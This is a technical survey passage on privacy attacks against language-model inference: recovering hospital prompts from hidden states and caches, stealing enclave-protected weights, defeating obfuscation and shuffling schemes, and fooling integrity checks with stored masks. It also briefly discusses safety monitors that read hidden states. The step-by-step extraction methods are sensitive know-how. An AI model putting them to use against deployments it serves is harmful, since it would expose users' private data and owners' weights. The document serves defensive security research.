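*Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) gives the same result for each layer separately. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) extends it to the model's output, where the complete list of next-token probabilities also almost surely identifies the prompt.

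Collisions can be built by hand, for example by giving two tokens identical rows in the embedding matrix, so that swapping one for the other doesn't change the model's internal state. Random starting weights have no chance of producing identical rows.

### What finite precision changes

Hu and colleagues caution that the proof uses real numbers with unlimited digits, while computers round. A hidden state in Llama-3-8B consists of 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, so it can take at most 2^65,536 values. There are about 2^66,000 possible prompts of 3,900 tokens, so some of them must produce the same hidden state at the last token. This limit matters less to an attacker who has the states at every position, because each new state only has to distinguish between 128,000 possible tokens.

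Rounding could also give different short prompts the same internal state, which experiments can test for. Nikolaou and colleagues took 100,000 texts from Wikipedia, web pages and computer code, and compared the last-token states of every pair, about five billion in all. They tested six models (GPT-2, Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Mistral, Phi-4-mini and TinyStories), some in several sizes. They counted a distance below 0.000001 as a collision and found none. In Llama 3.1 8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.620 after the last.

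They also searched where collisions seemed most likely, by taking the ten prompts with the closest states and adding every token in the vocabulary to each. For the smallest Gemma 3 model, this gave over 343 billion pairs, again without a collision. In another test, 10,000 different passages all ended with "Complete this: The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy". The model can predict "dog" without the earlier text, but the final states still differed between passages.

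Rounding the weights of three models to eight or four bits didn't help either, as the closest states ended up farther apart than before. These tests cover a tiny fraction of all possible prompts, so they can't rule out a rare collision. But such a collision would protect only the two of the hospital's records involved.

### Testing one position at a time

Even when a state is unique to one prompt, an attacker still has to find that prompt. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are 128,000^100 possible prompts of 100 tokens, a number with 511 digits. Nikolaou and colleagues avoid searching through them all with an algorithm called SIPIT, which uses the fact that the state at each position depends only on the text up to that point.

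Take a vocabulary of three words, and pretend that each hidden state is a single number. The attacker has copied the states 0.31 and 0.78, and knows the model's weights:

| Text the attacker tries | Resulting last state | Observed state | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| fever | 0.31 | 0.31 | Yes |
| cough | 0.87 | 0.31 | No |
| rash | 0.52 | 0.31 | No |
| fever fever | 0.12 | 0.78 | No |
| fever cough | 0.45 | 0.78 | No |
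| fever rash | 0.78 | 0.78 | Yes |

Once the attacker knows that the first word is "fever", they only need to consider texts that begin with it. For a prompt of T tokens and a vocabulary of size V, the algorithm needs at most T · V tests. For 100 tokens and a vocabulary of 128,000, that is 12.8 million tests.

In practice the algorithm needs to try far fewer tokens, because it doesn't try them in random order. It calculates which direction the input vector would have to move to bring the state closer to the observed one, and tries the tokens in that direction first. In tests on Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, it found the correct token after trying less than 0.25% of the vocabulary on average.

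SIPIT also tolerates some noise. In the second position of the example, the candidate states are at least 0.33 apart. If the observed state is off by less than half of that, 0.165, the right word's state is still the closest. This margin covers the small rounding differences between the attacker's hardware and the operator's.

Nikolaou and colleagues recovered every prompt they tried:

| Model | Prompts | Length | Average time per prompt |
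|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 100 | 20 tokens | 28 s |
| GPT-2 small | 150 | 100 tokens | 107 to 146 s |
| Mistral 7B, four-bit weights | 50 | 10 tokens | 112 s |
| Llama 3.1 8B, four-bit weights | 50 | 10 tokens | 549 s |

Trying tokens in random order took over an hour for the 20-token prompts. At the speed of the Llama test, a 512-token patient record would take about eight hours on one A100 GPU, assuming each candidate token takes no longer to test in a longer text. That is quick enough to recover one important record, though recovering every patient's would be slow.

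The algorithm needs the states at all positions in one layer. The theorem guarantees that the last position's state alone identifies the prompt, but an attacker who has only that state lacks the earlier ones needed for a step-by-step search. Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for this case to future work.

### Common words are the hardest to recover

Słowikowski and Majewski (July 2026) studied recovering prompts from the last layer in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*. They used ten-token English prompts and GPT-2 small, which has less than a three-thousandth as many weights as Llama 3.1 405B. They gave the attacker the model's weights and tested no defences.

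The newer method adjusts an input vector freely until it reproduces the observed state, then looks for a real token nearby. It recovered 66.9% of the prompts exactly with 2,000 candidate tokens per position, and 97.5% with 10,000 candidates and twice as many adjustments. SIPIT recovered all 100 prompts used for comparison and took 0.65 seconds per token, compared with 17.8 to 30.6 seconds for the newer method.

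Most of the method's errors involved words like "the", "and" and "of", whose embeddings lie so close together that a tiny error in the vector produces the wrong word. The method almost never missed names, technical terms or digits. If larger models behave the same way, an imperfect attack on a patient record would still recover the drug names and doses, even if it lost some of the grammar.

The attacker can also check the recovered text without having the original, because running the correct text through the model should reproduce the observed states. The accumulated mismatch was about 10⁻¹¹ for correct prompts. When a prompt contained an error, the mismatch jumped at the first wrong token and was about ten orders of magnitude larger by the end. Słowikowski and Majewski recommend treating last-layer states as being as sensitive as the text.

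### Long prompts and unknown weights

Real prompts are longer than ten tokens, and some attackers don't know the weights. *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Dong, Meng and colleagues, 2025, a different team from PUMA's) covers both problems. It considers one attacker who has a copy of the weights and another who doesn't but can submit texts to the model and record the resulting states, as a company hired to monitor the model might.

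They developed two attacks for each. The first, embedding recovery, starts with blank input vectors w and adjusts them to minimise

‖F(w) − h‖²

where F stands for the model's layers up to the exposed one and h is the observed state. It then replaces each vector with the token whose embedding is most similar. This works well near the start of the model. Deeper in, a small change to the input has such an exaggerated effect on the calculation that the adjustments go astray.

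Token basis selection solves this by limiting how the input vectors can change. It builds each one from a fixed set of perpendicular vectors b₁, b₂ and so on:

w = z₁b₁ + z₂b₂ + … + z₄₀₉₆b₄₀₉₆

The attack adjusts only the coefficients z, about 4,000 per token for Llama-3-8B, and a bounded function keeps the result from growing too large. An older approach gives every token in the vocabulary its own adjustable weight. It has over 120,000 unknowns per token and recovered nothing useful.

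Dong and colleagues compared these two attacks on 479 short prompts, using Llama-2-7B. The token F1 score in the table runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of recovered tokens that are correct with the share of original tokens that the attack recovered.

| Exposed layer, out of 32 | Attack | Token F1 | Prompts recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Embedding recovery | 88.2 | 53% |
| 8 | Token basis selection | 82.6 | 48% |
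| 16 | Token basis selection | 69.1 | 32% |
| 24 | Token basis selection | 75.3 | 27% |
| 32 | Token basis selection | 56.0 | 4% |

These attacks are less exact at deeper layers, but they still recover most of the tokens. Smaller adjustments gave better results on long prompts. From the middle layer of Llama-3-8B, the attack recovered a 4,112-token medical question with an F1 score of 86.88. It recovered none of the long prompts in that set of tests word for word. In one, it changed "friend" to "boyfriend" because the two have similar embeddings. Elsewhere it inserted stray words from other languages, but a reader could still follow the patient's account.

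The team used six models: Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. Larger size did not protect a model. On mental-health questions, Llama-3.3-70B was about as easy to attack as Llama-3-8B, although each attack took seven times as long. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B was the most exposed, and in the best runs the attack recovered at least half of its long programming prompts exactly.

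Attackers without the weights have two options. One relies on the fact that many models are modified versions of public ones, and related models produce similar internal states. The attacker identifies the target's model family, trains the public model to imitate the target's states, and runs token basis selection on the imitation. This worked poorly, with a best F1 score of 43 against a medical version of Llama-3.

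In the other attack, the attacker submits texts, records the hidden states they produce, and trains a translation model to turn such states back into text. Fewer than 10,000 general-purpose examples were enough to reach an F1 score of 91 on mental-health questions put to the 70-billion-weight Llama. On programming questions, which the examples hardly covered, the best score was 60. The translation can also skip whole sentences, an error the attacker can't see in the output the way they could see a stray foreign word.

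For short prompts, an attacker with the weights would now do better with SIPIT because it recovers the exact text. The translation attack is more worrying for a model owner who hopes that keeping the weights secret will also keep the hospital's prompts secret.

### Volunteers who host part of a model

Some systems expose hidden states by design. Petals, for example, lets people run a large model together, with each volunteer hosting a few layers. The user's computer turns the prompt into vectors and processes the first layers, so no volunteer receives the text. Luo, Yu and Xiao (2025), in *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks*, attacked this arrangement from the position of a volunteer who doesn't know the other layers.

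Their attack rests on a simple observation. They gave a model the sentences "Look at the dog sitting on the floor" and "Look at the cat sitting on the floor". After the first layer, the states differed greatly at the fourth word and only slightly at the words that followed. A state therefore consists mostly of information about its own token, plus a small contribution from the earlier ones:

state at position i = g(token i) + small effect of tokens 1 to i − 1

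Internal states for the same token form clusters, which a small neural network can learn to recognise. The network handles each position separately, so prompts can be any length and a wrong guess at one position doesn't affect the next.

Luo and colleagues tested three attackers with different resources. The costs below are estimates for Phi-3.5, a model with 3.8 billion weights, at the prices that Google and OpenAI charged for queries in late 2024:

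| Attacker's own text | Tokens submitted | Cost | Tokens recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the victims' prompts | 2.4 million | $3 to $6 | Over 90% at every layer tested |
| On different subjects | 73 million | $91 to $183 | 81% to 97% on prompts with personal details |
| None | 32,064 | 4 to 8 cents | 92% after the first layer, 14% after the last |

The second attacker must handle tokens that never appear in the training text. A network trained on Wikipedia recovered 98% of tokens from other Wikipedia articles but only 61% from a set of questions and answers, because about a quarter of the tokens in that set were missing from its training text. The remedy was to place each missing token at the end of random sequences and record the states. Although the sequences are meaningless, the states form clusters in roughly the right places.

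The third attacker submits each token in the vocabulary only once. The attacker labels the states that can be identified confidently, trains the network on them, and uses a public language model to guess the rest. The attack works well where the clusters are far apart but fails near the end of the model, where they overlap.

These experiments used models of up to 36 layers. Luo and colleagues expect the attacks to work on deeper models too, since they found similar clusters in the 80-layer Llama-3.1-70B, but they didn't run the attacks on it.

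### What noise and rounding cost

A user's computer could blur the states before anyone else receives them. Dong and colleagues tried four ways to do this in the middle layer of Llama-3-8B and tested each against the translation attack. They measured the model's quality with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25%. Without a defence, the model scored 65% and the attack's F1 score was 88.8.

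| Defence | Setting | Model's MMLU score | Effect on the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation (rounding the weights) | 8 bits | 65% | None |
| Quantisation | 4 bits | 62% | F1 falls to 88.6 |
| Dropout (setting random values to zero) | 70% or more of the values | Close to guessing | Recovered text still partly resembles the original |
| Noise in the input vectors | Standard deviation 0.01 | Below 40% | Almost none |
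| Noise in the input vectors | Standard deviation 0.05 or more | Close to guessing | Stops it |
| Laplace noise in the hidden states | ε = 5,000 | Slightly lower | None |

With dropout, the recovered text still scored above 70 out of 100 for similarity in meaning to the original. The leak is less serious than this score suggests, because an attack that got no tokens right scored 44 on the same measure in another test. But this much dropout also made the model useless.

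Laplace noise is a standard tool of differential privacy, which limits how much an observer can learn from a released value. If x and x′ are two possible inputs, the noise guarantees that

P(output | x) ≤ e^ε · P(output | x′)

With ε = 1, no output is more than about 2.7 times as likely under one prompt as under another. With ε = 5,000, the factor is e^5,000, so the guarantee offers no practical protection. Dong and colleagues found that adding noise degraded the model's answers before it weakened the attack.

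Noise does stop some attacks. In these tests, token basis selection recovered nothing meaningful even at the lowest level of Laplace noise. Luo and colleagues had a similar result with Split-N-Denoise, which adds noise to the input vectors. On GPT-2, it cut the share of recovered tokens from over 94% to between 5% and 7%. But the model began to produce strings such as "The The The", and its output scored below 0.3 on a measure of meaning where 0.8 indicates a good match.

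Removing the information that identifies the prompt is difficult because the model's remaining layers need it too. To summarise a patient's record, for example, a model needs largely the same facts that a defence would have to hide. The models tested had all learned from clean text, so one trained to work with noisy states might tolerate more noise. For existing models, Dong and colleagues recommend protecting the whole computation, with enclaves on the main processor and the GPU as the most practical option. Attacks on states that a system has shuffled or only partly shielded need different methods.

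### What an attacker needs

All of these attacks need access to the hidden states. Most also need the model's weights, a related model, or the ability to submit many texts and record the resulting states.

The cloud operator in an ordinary deployment easily meets these conditions. An enclave changes this only if the hidden states never leave it unprotected. If the weights stay inside protected GPUs but hidden states travel between them unencrypted, the operator could sign up as a customer, submit its own prompts, record the traffic and train a translation model.

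Nobody in these studies attacked a proprietary model, and the largest target had 70 billion weights. The theorem doesn't depend on size, so the main reasons to expect a frontier model to be harder to attack are the secrecy of its weights and the computation needed for the search. The proof doesn't cover models that process text in both directions, such as BERT, although Luo and colleagues' method worked at least as well on BERT.

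A summary of the states holds less information than the states themselves. For a 512-token record, one layer of Llama-3-8B produces 512 vectors with about 2.1 million numbers in total. If the operator keeps only their average, 4,096 numbers remain, and SIPIT no longer has a first state to match. An average can still reveal a lot about the text. Słowikowski and Majewski cite earlier work that trained a model to reconstruct text from single vectors representing whole passages, improving its guesses step by step. A safety score reveals much less, because a 16-bit score has only 65,536 possible values, far too few to identify one record among all possible ones.

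### Deleting the prompt from a log

Suppose the cloud operator logs each request's prompt, hidden states and safety score to investigate faults. The hospital asks the operator to remove patient data, so the operator deletes every prompt but leaves the hidden states. For a 512-token record, the states from one layer of Llama-3-8B take up about 4 megabytes. Anyone who has the log and the model's weights can run SIPIT on these states to recover the patient's name, date of birth and diagnosis.

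Removing the name from the prompt column also leaves the log vulnerable, because the model computed the states from the original text and the name can still be recovered from them. This remains true for as long as a copy of the model exists, and the weights of Llama-3 are public. A better attack developed in five years would also work on states recorded today.

Nikolaou and colleagues argue that data-protection rules should treat stored hidden states like the prompts they came from. They contrast this with a 2024 opinion by Hamburg's data protection commissioner that a language model's weights are not personal data, because training turns the original texts into abstract mathematical representations. That opinion is about what remains of the training data in the weights and doesn't address the states a model computes from a user's prompt, even though those states can contain the whole prompt.

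To delete a patient's record, the operator therefore has to delete the hidden states and the key-value cache as well, including any copies in backups. This would be easier if the software encrypted the prompt, the states and the cache under keys used only for that request, because destroying every copy of those keys would make all the stored data unreadable. This works only if the software never wrote the states to disk unencrypted, for example in a crash report.

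## Protecting part of a model or scrambling its internal state

Computing on encrypted or split values is slow, and many data centres, laptops and phones have GPUs without hardware protection. Designers who want normal speed on ordinary chips therefore compromise. Some protect only part of the computation and run the rest on an unprotected GPU. Others shuffle or rotate the internal values, or mask them with noise, before letting the operator compute on them.

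These schemes also protect different secrets. Some hide the weights from the person who runs the model, and others hide the prompt from that person. A scheme that protects the weights may not protect the prompt, and vice versa.

### Some functions inside an enclave

The simplest compromise runs a few sensitive layers inside an enclave and the rest outside. Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026) criticise this in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* because it protects only some of the weights and leaves the GPU underused. A related arrangement splits the layers between the hospital's machines and the cloud, but this exposes hidden states, as Petals does. *From Prompts to Responses* examines how the replies can also leak.

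Later designs divide the work by type of operation. The enclave does the light steps, such as softmax and normalisation, and the GPU does the matrix multiplications. The enclave disguises whatever it sends to the GPU and removes the disguise from the result.

Suppose the enclave wants the GPU to multiply x = (2, 3) by a column of weights W = (4, 5). The right answer is 2 · 4 + 3 · 5 = 23. The enclave adds a random mask m = (10, 20) and sends (12, 23) instead:

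GPU returns: 12 · 4 + 23 · 5 = 163

Effect of the mask: 10 · 4 + 20 · 5 = 140

Enclave subtracts: 163 − 140 = 23

If the enclave draws a new mask every time and does its arithmetic modulo a large prime, the masked values reveal nothing about x to the GPU, just as one additive share reveals nothing to a server. But computing the mask's effect takes as much multiplication as the enclave was meant to avoid. Saini and colleagues measured this on LLaMA-3 8B with an Intel SGX enclave. With new masks, the first token of the reply to a 128-token prompt took 187 seconds.

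A shortcut is to prepare a few masks n₁ to n_K in advance, store their effects, and mix them in random proportions:

m = α₁n₁ + … + α_K n_K

mW = α₁(n₁W) + … + α_K(n_K W)

This reduced the wait to 3.61 seconds. Across the tests, new masks were 37 to 55 times slower than stored ones.

### Why stored masks fail

In the small example, suppose the enclave has stored only the mask (10, 20). It can send out multiples such as (30, 60) or (50, 100), but the second number is always twice the first. An attacker can therefore double the first number and subtract the second, and the mask disappears:

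With mask (10, 20): 2 · 12 − 23 = 1

With mask (30, 60): 2 · 32 − 63 = 1

Both results equal 2 · 2 − 3, which depends only on the secret x. With vectors of 14,336 numbers and ten stored masks, the noise covers ten directions and leaves the other 14,326 exposed.

Saini and colleagues used this to attack a design called TransLinkGuard, which shuffles the model's weights and keeps the correct order inside the enclave. Their attacker controls everything outside the enclave and proceeds in three steps:

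1. Send the enclave a vector of zeros about a dozen times. The output is pure noise, which reveals the ten directions.
2. Send a vector with a single 1 in it, filter out the noise, and see which position the 1 has moved to.
3. Repeat this for every position, then put the weights back in order.

The attack took about 6 minutes per layer for LLaMA-3 8B, so all 32 layers would take a little over three hours. For a model with 405 billion weights, one layer took about 101 minutes. The stolen 8B model scored the same as the original on a mathematics test. It generated 240 tokens per second instead of 18 because it no longer needed the enclave. Storing more masks lengthened the attack only in proportion to their number.

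The researchers simulated TransLinkGuard with stored masks and attacked that simulation. They argue that any such design needs stored masks to run a large model at a useful speed. A version with new masks would resist the attack but would bring the long waits they measured.

Two other systems, Soter and TSQP, use stored values to detect when a GPU returns false results. Their enclaves mix the real data with test inputs whose correct outputs are already known. Because every test is a combination of the same few stored inputs, an attacker can learn to recognise the tests, return correct results for them and falsify everything else. If the hospital relied on such a check, the operator could alter a patient's summary without being caught.

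### Disguised weights on a user's device

Some designs disguise the weights themselves before giving them to the GPU. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, found that several published disguises combine just four operations:

- shuffling the columns of a weight matrix
- multiplying each column by a secret number
- changing a small fraction of the entries
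- adding a low-rank matrix, meaning one built from a few repeating patterns.

Designers chose these transformations because the enclave can undo each one with little computation. But none of them fully hides the direction in which a column points. Suppose the secret model has a column (3, 4), and the scheme doubles it to (6, 8) and moves it to another position. Companies often build their models by fine-tuning a public one, so the attacker can look up the public model's version of the column, say (3.1, 3.9). The attacker can match it to (6, 8) because the two are almost parallel.

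Zhou and colleagues' attack, called Collapse, compares several disguised versions of the same weights, which it can collect because the schemes regularly change their keys as a precaution. It lines up the columns, removes the added patterns and locates the changed entries. It then trains the result on a small amount of data, typically less than 1% of what the owner used. The resulting model performs about as well as the secret one but is not an exact copy.

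The attack exposed a weakness shared by ArrowCloak, TSQP and LoRO, all published at leading conferences in 2025. Zhou and colleagues then proposed a stronger disguise that also mixes columns and alters the rows. On average, it left the attacker with a model no more accurate than one built without seeing any weights. However, they tested it only against the existing form of Collapse, on models of up to 1.5 billion weights, and don't claim it is secure against other attacks.

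### Shuffles that a model can compute with

To protect the prompt, a designer needs a disguise that survives the model's calculations. Shuffling is attractive because many nonlinear functions treat each number separately. Shuffling a vector x before applying such a function f gives the same result as shuffling afterwards:

f(π(x)) = π(f(x))

Here π is the shuffle. Mathematicians call this property equivariance, and the equivariant encryption proposed in *Encrypted Large Model Inference* takes its name from it. For matrix products, the designer shuffles the weights to match. If the matrix P performs the shuffle and its transpose Pᵀ reverses it, then

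(xP)(PᵀW) = xW

The same equation holds if P is a rotation. But a rotation mixes the numbers in a vector, so unlike a shuffle, it generally gives a different result when applied before a nonlinear function than when applied after it. In either case, the equations guarantee only that the disguised model gives the right answer, not that the disguise hides anything.

A scheme called STIP applies this to three parties. The developer gives the server shuffled weights and tells the user how to shuffle the prompt's vectors. The server runs the model as usual, and the user unscrambles the result. *CENTAUR* (2024) adds secret sharing for most of the attention step, but still reveals shuffled values at the nonlinear steps.

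*PermLLM* also splits values into shares for the matrix products. At each nonlinear step, the user receives the shuffled values, applies the function directly, and returns the results to the shared computation. This avoids the slowest part of a multi-party protocol. In PermLLM's tests on a simulated network between two nearby cities, one layer of a large model took 0.12 seconds, compared with 11.45 seconds for PUMA. ChatGLM-6B, a model with about 6 billion weights, generated a token roughly every three seconds.

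The security argument relies on the number of possible shuffles. For a model with h attention heads (parts of a layer that each compute their own attention scores) and a prompt of n tokens, PermLLM shuffles the scores within each head and then shuffles the heads. The number of arrangements is

h! · (n!)^h

With 32 attention heads, even a one-token prompt has 32! possible orderings, which is more than 2^117. A hidden state of 4,096 numbers has over 2^43,250. PermLLM concedes that its method has no proof of secrecy in the strict sense but considers the leakage very small.

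### Sorting instead of guessing

Thomas, Zahran and colleagues (2025) broke shuffled transformer states five months after *CENTAUR* stated that nobody had done so. Their paper, *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs*, showed that an attacker doesn't need to find the right arrangement. They later published an expanded version as *Hidden No More*.

Like SIPIT, their attack runs candidate tokens through the model and compares the resulting states with the observed one. The difference is that it sorts the numbers in both states first. Suppose the attacker has observed the shuffled state (0.9, 0.2, 0.5), which becomes (0.2, 0.5, 0.9) when sorted:

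| Candidate | State | Sorted state | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| fever | (0.5, 0.9, 0.2) | (0.2, 0.5, 0.9) | Yes |
| cough | (0.1, 0.8, 0.4) | (0.1, 0.4, 0.8) | No |
| rash | (0.7, 0.3, 0.6) | (0.3, 0.6, 0.7) | No |

Sorting works just as well for 4,096 numbers as for three, however many arrangements there are.

If the scheme has also shuffled the tokens' positions, the attacker compares each candidate with all the observed states. Only the first token's state is independent of every other token, so the attacker can identify it with a one-word text. The attacker then sets that state aside and looks for the second token's state in the same way.

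Thomas and colleagues tried this on 1,000 prompts of up to 50 tokens. With both kinds of shuffling, they recovered at least 99% of the prompts exactly from Gemma 2 2B and at least 97.6% from Llama 3.1 8B, at every layer tested. They used a language model to pick which tokens to try first, so they had to try only about 100 per position.

The attacker needs a usable copy of the model. In STIP and Centaur, the server has one, because it can run candidates through the shuffled weights. The server lacks the embedding matrix, but many models reuse that matrix to score the output tokens, and the server has the reused copy in shuffled form. For other models, it can collect vectors from customers' requests until it has built up a vocabulary.

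PermLLM is less clearly broken. Thomas and colleagues count it among the broken schemes because anyone who receives its shuffled states could recover the prompt. But in PermLLM's design the recipient is the user, who already knows the prompt and doesn't have the weights. The attack would matter if a hospital delegated the user's role to an outside server that could also obtain the model. For functions such as GeLU, PermLLM uses shuffles that can move any number to any place in the whole table of hidden states, and Thomas and colleagues didn't break shuffles of this kind.

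### A count is not a proof

Having a large number of possible arrangements only prevents an attacker from trying them one at a time. Newspaper letter-substitution puzzles have 26!, or about 4 × 10^26, possible substitutions, yet people solve them by hand using what the substitution leaves unchanged, such as how often each letter occurs. Shuffling a vector also leaves some properties unchanged, including its total, its largest number and its sorted list.

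A security proof has to cover every feasible attack, including ones nobody has thought of. Cryptographers often use a test in which the attacker chooses two prompts, receives the disguised form of one, and has to say which it is. The scheme passes if no feasible attack does noticeably better than guessing. An additive share passes because it is equally likely to have come from either prompt. Shuffling fails the test because it changes only the order of the numbers. If one prompt produces 1, 2 and 3 and the other produces 1, 2 and 4, an attacker who sees a 4 knows it came from the second prompt.

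STIP and Centaur also cited a theorem about distance correlation, a statistical measure of how closely two quantities are related. According to the theorem, a vector that has gone through random weights and a shuffle is on average no more correlated with the original than a single random weighted sum of its numbers is. Both papers inferred from this that shuffled states reveal very little.

Thomas and colleagues raised three objections. First, a single weighted sum can reveal a lot, since it may differ for every word in the vocabulary and the attacker only has to find the word whose sum matches. Second, they proved that one pair of quantities can have a lower distance correlation than another and still be easier to reconstruct from each other. Third, the theorem applies to one vector at a time, whereas the attack relies on how each token's state depends on the tokens before it. The theorem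 may well be true, but it doesn't establish whether someone can recover the prompt.

### Adding noise or dividing the tokens

Noise and shuffling seemed to work better together than separately. When Thomas and colleagues added a little noise to the input vectors of Gemma 2 2B without shuffling, the recovered text scored 0.93 out of 1 for similarity to the original. When they also shuffled the vectors, the score fell to 0.07, and the model did about as well as before on a broad set of tasks. They called the combination a possible solution but warned that a better attack might defeat it. *Hidden No More* then reported in its abstract that their attack remained effective against various defences based on shuffling and noise.

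Their own replacement, *Cascade* (2025), divides the prompt's tokens among several servers instead of shuffling them. It offers no cryptographic guarantee, but this makes it faster and lets it run larger models. Dividing the tokens obstructs the step-by-step search, which requires all the earlier tokens. A server that has access to only every third position has to guess three tokens at a time, which means about 2 × 10^15 combinations instead of 128,000 for a vocabulary of 128,000.

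This is again only a count of the possible combinations, and a language model could rule out most of them as nonsense. As in multi-party computation, the hospital would also have to trust the servers not to pool their tokens.

### Shuffled caches

*Shadow in the Cache* also proposed a defence, called KV-Cloak, which disguises the key-value cache in blocks, typically of 16 tokens. For the value vectors in a block, which form the rows of a table V, it computes

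C = S · P · (V · M + A)

M rotates the numbers within each row. A adds a marker to one row so that authorised software can later undo the shuffle. P shuffles the rows, and S mixes them together. KV-Cloak uses a new shuffle P for every block but keeps S, M and the marker the same. A block of b tokens has b! possible shuffles, or about 2.1 × 10^13 for b = 16.

*When Shuffling Fails* (Yi, Cheng and colleagues, November 2026) broke this defence with a prompt that repeats one token. In the first layer, a value vector depends only on its own token, so all 16 rows of V are identical and shuffling them changes nothing. Only the marker moves, and it can be in 16 places, so the attacker sees 16 different results instead of 2.1 × 10^13.

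Subtracting one of these results from another cancels the repeated token and leaves only the marker's effect:

C_i − C_j = (s_i − s_j)aᵀ

Here a is the marker, and s_i and s_j are columns of the secret matrix S. The attacker can work out the marker and S from these differences. The attacker also knows which token the prompt repeated, and can use that token's original vector to work out the rotation M.

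The marker lands in a random place each time, so the attacker needs about 54 blocks on average to see all 16 results. In tests on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a 1,024-token prompt was long enough in 60 of 100 trials, and a 2,048-token prompt was always long enough. The attacker can then remove the disguise from other users' blocks and look up each row in a table of value vectors computed from the public model.

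Yi and colleagues tested the attack on 3,000 real user prompts and eleven models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion weights. The attack recovered every token in every complete block. It also worked on caches from vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. KV-Cloak's developers confirmed the vulnerability on November 17.

The attack doesn't reveal the order of the tokens within a block, although the blocks stay in order. When Yi and colleagues used a language model to arrange the tokens, it put only 29% in the right position and reconstructed one of 602 prompts exactly. But an attacker often doesn't need the order, since a list of the words in a patient's record could include the diagnosis and the drugs. In another test, the attacker knew the wording around a secret, such as a password or medical record number, and had 100 candidates for it. Using the recovered tokens, the attacker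 identified the right one 97.5% of the time.

The attack requires the operator to submit its own prompt under the same secrets as the victim's. Yi and colleagues didn't measure how often real services allow this. Changing all the secrets after the attacker had worked them out reduced recovery from 100% to 0.4%, until the attacker repeated the procedure. Two other shuffling schemes, including PermLLM, showed the same collapse in row arrangements when given repeated tokens, but an attacker would need a different method to recover the text from each.

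Yi and colleagues' replacement, VeilKV, applies standard encryption to the stored cache and checks that nobody has altered it. Protecting a cache for Llama 3.1 8B took VeilKV 103 to 555 milliseconds, depending on prompt length, compared with 32 to 33 milliseconds for KV-Cloak. VeilKV must decrypt the cache before the model can use it, so it protects the cache only in storage, and the computation still needs a trusted environment.

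### The case for newer schemes

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make the case for scrambling in *Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation*. They argue that cryptography is still too slow for industry and that many existing clusters contain chips without hardware protection. They want a method that works with companies' existing chips and software.

In their tests, several earlier scrambling methods that disguise only the prompt reduced accuracy by more than 30%, while attackers still recovered over half the tokens. *No Free Lunch Theorem for Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference* (2024) studies the same trade-off between privacy and usefulness for prompts that a user randomises before sending.

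Covariant obfuscation disguises the prompt and the model together. The user creates a secret code that replaces every token in the vocabulary with another, so "fever" might always become "lamp". The user then rearranges the model's embedding and output matrices to match, disguises the other weights with noise and invertible matrices, and uploads the model to the cloud. After that, the user sends coded prompts and decodes the replies.

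Lin and colleagues tested their system, AloePri, on DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, which has 671 billion weights and is far larger than the models in the homomorphic and multi-party tests. Accuracy fell by at most 3.5% and the model ran about as fast as the ordinary version, so the hospital would notice little difference. The attacks they tried recovered fewer than 5% of the tokens.

The scheme assumes a semi-honest server and requires the user to have the weights in order to disguise them. That is fine for a public model, but the model owner in the hospital example would have to give the user the weights it wants to protect.

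The coded prompts are vulnerable because each token always gets the same replacement. Lin and colleagues consider an attacker who counts how often tokens appear. An operator could also learn part of the code from a known text. If the hospital pasted a public treatment guideline into a prompt and the operator recognised it, the operator would learn the code for every token in it. Changing the code regularly would limit the damage, but the hospital would have to disguise and upload the model again each time.

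The 5% figure comes from the designers' own tests, which used existing attacks. It is encouraging evidence that the scheme resists those attacks, but KV-Cloak failed when another team designed an attack around its marker. Covariant obfuscation needs the same kind of test from people trying to break it.

Yi and colleagues mention two other schemes from 2026. GELO mixes hidden states differently for each batch, and its developers identify repeated text and surviving relationships between vectors as sources of leakage. ConjFormer runs a model on rotated states. Rotations preserve lengths and angles. For example, rotating (3, 4) by 90 degrees gives (−4, 3), which still has length 5.

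These surviving quantities can be enough to recognise a text. In a side experiment, Yi and colleagues disguised blocks of 16 tokens with secret rotations and scaling, then compared each block with 100 candidate texts. They used only summary numbers describing how the vectors relate to each other, without working out any of the secrets. They identified the right text for 258 of 602 blocks from a Qwen model and 402 of 602 from a Llama model, compared with about six for each model by guessing.

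## What authorised readers, outputs and traffic still give away

The labels in the hospital's system allow nobody to read the hidden states, but several people have good reasons to. If the model starts writing nonsense, an engineer would normally examine the values inside *run layers* to find the fault. A safety team might want a monitor, a program that scans the hidden states for signs of misuse. The auditor might want to know why one exchange got a bad score. The encryption that keeps the cloud operator out also blocks these people. Giving an engineer access to the hidden states would effectively reveal the patient's record, because anyone who has them can usually recover the prompt.

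### Inspecting what nobody may read

Nikolaou and colleagues want data-protection rules to treat stored hidden states like prompts, which favours secrecy. Pattern Labs and Anthropic avoided the conflict between secrecy and interpretability research, which studies a model through its internal values, by leaving that research out of their reference design.

South (2025), in *Private, Verifiable, and Auditable AI Systems*, points out that companies that run models for many users often have to log and monitor what the models do. Regulations frequently require this, while others can require companies to keep the same users' data confidential. South accepts that privacy and auditability sometimes conflict, but argues that cryptography and protected hardware can help reconcile them.

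Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*, reported in September that the new system Anthropic offers business customers combines zero data retention with automated monitoring for misuse. Zero retention limits how long the data exists but leaves it readable during the exchange, when the monitor has to process it.

The usual compromise is to run an approved check inside the protected compartment and release only its result, as the hospital's enclave does with the safety score. The parties have to agree on the code of *score*, the form of its result and how many times it may run.

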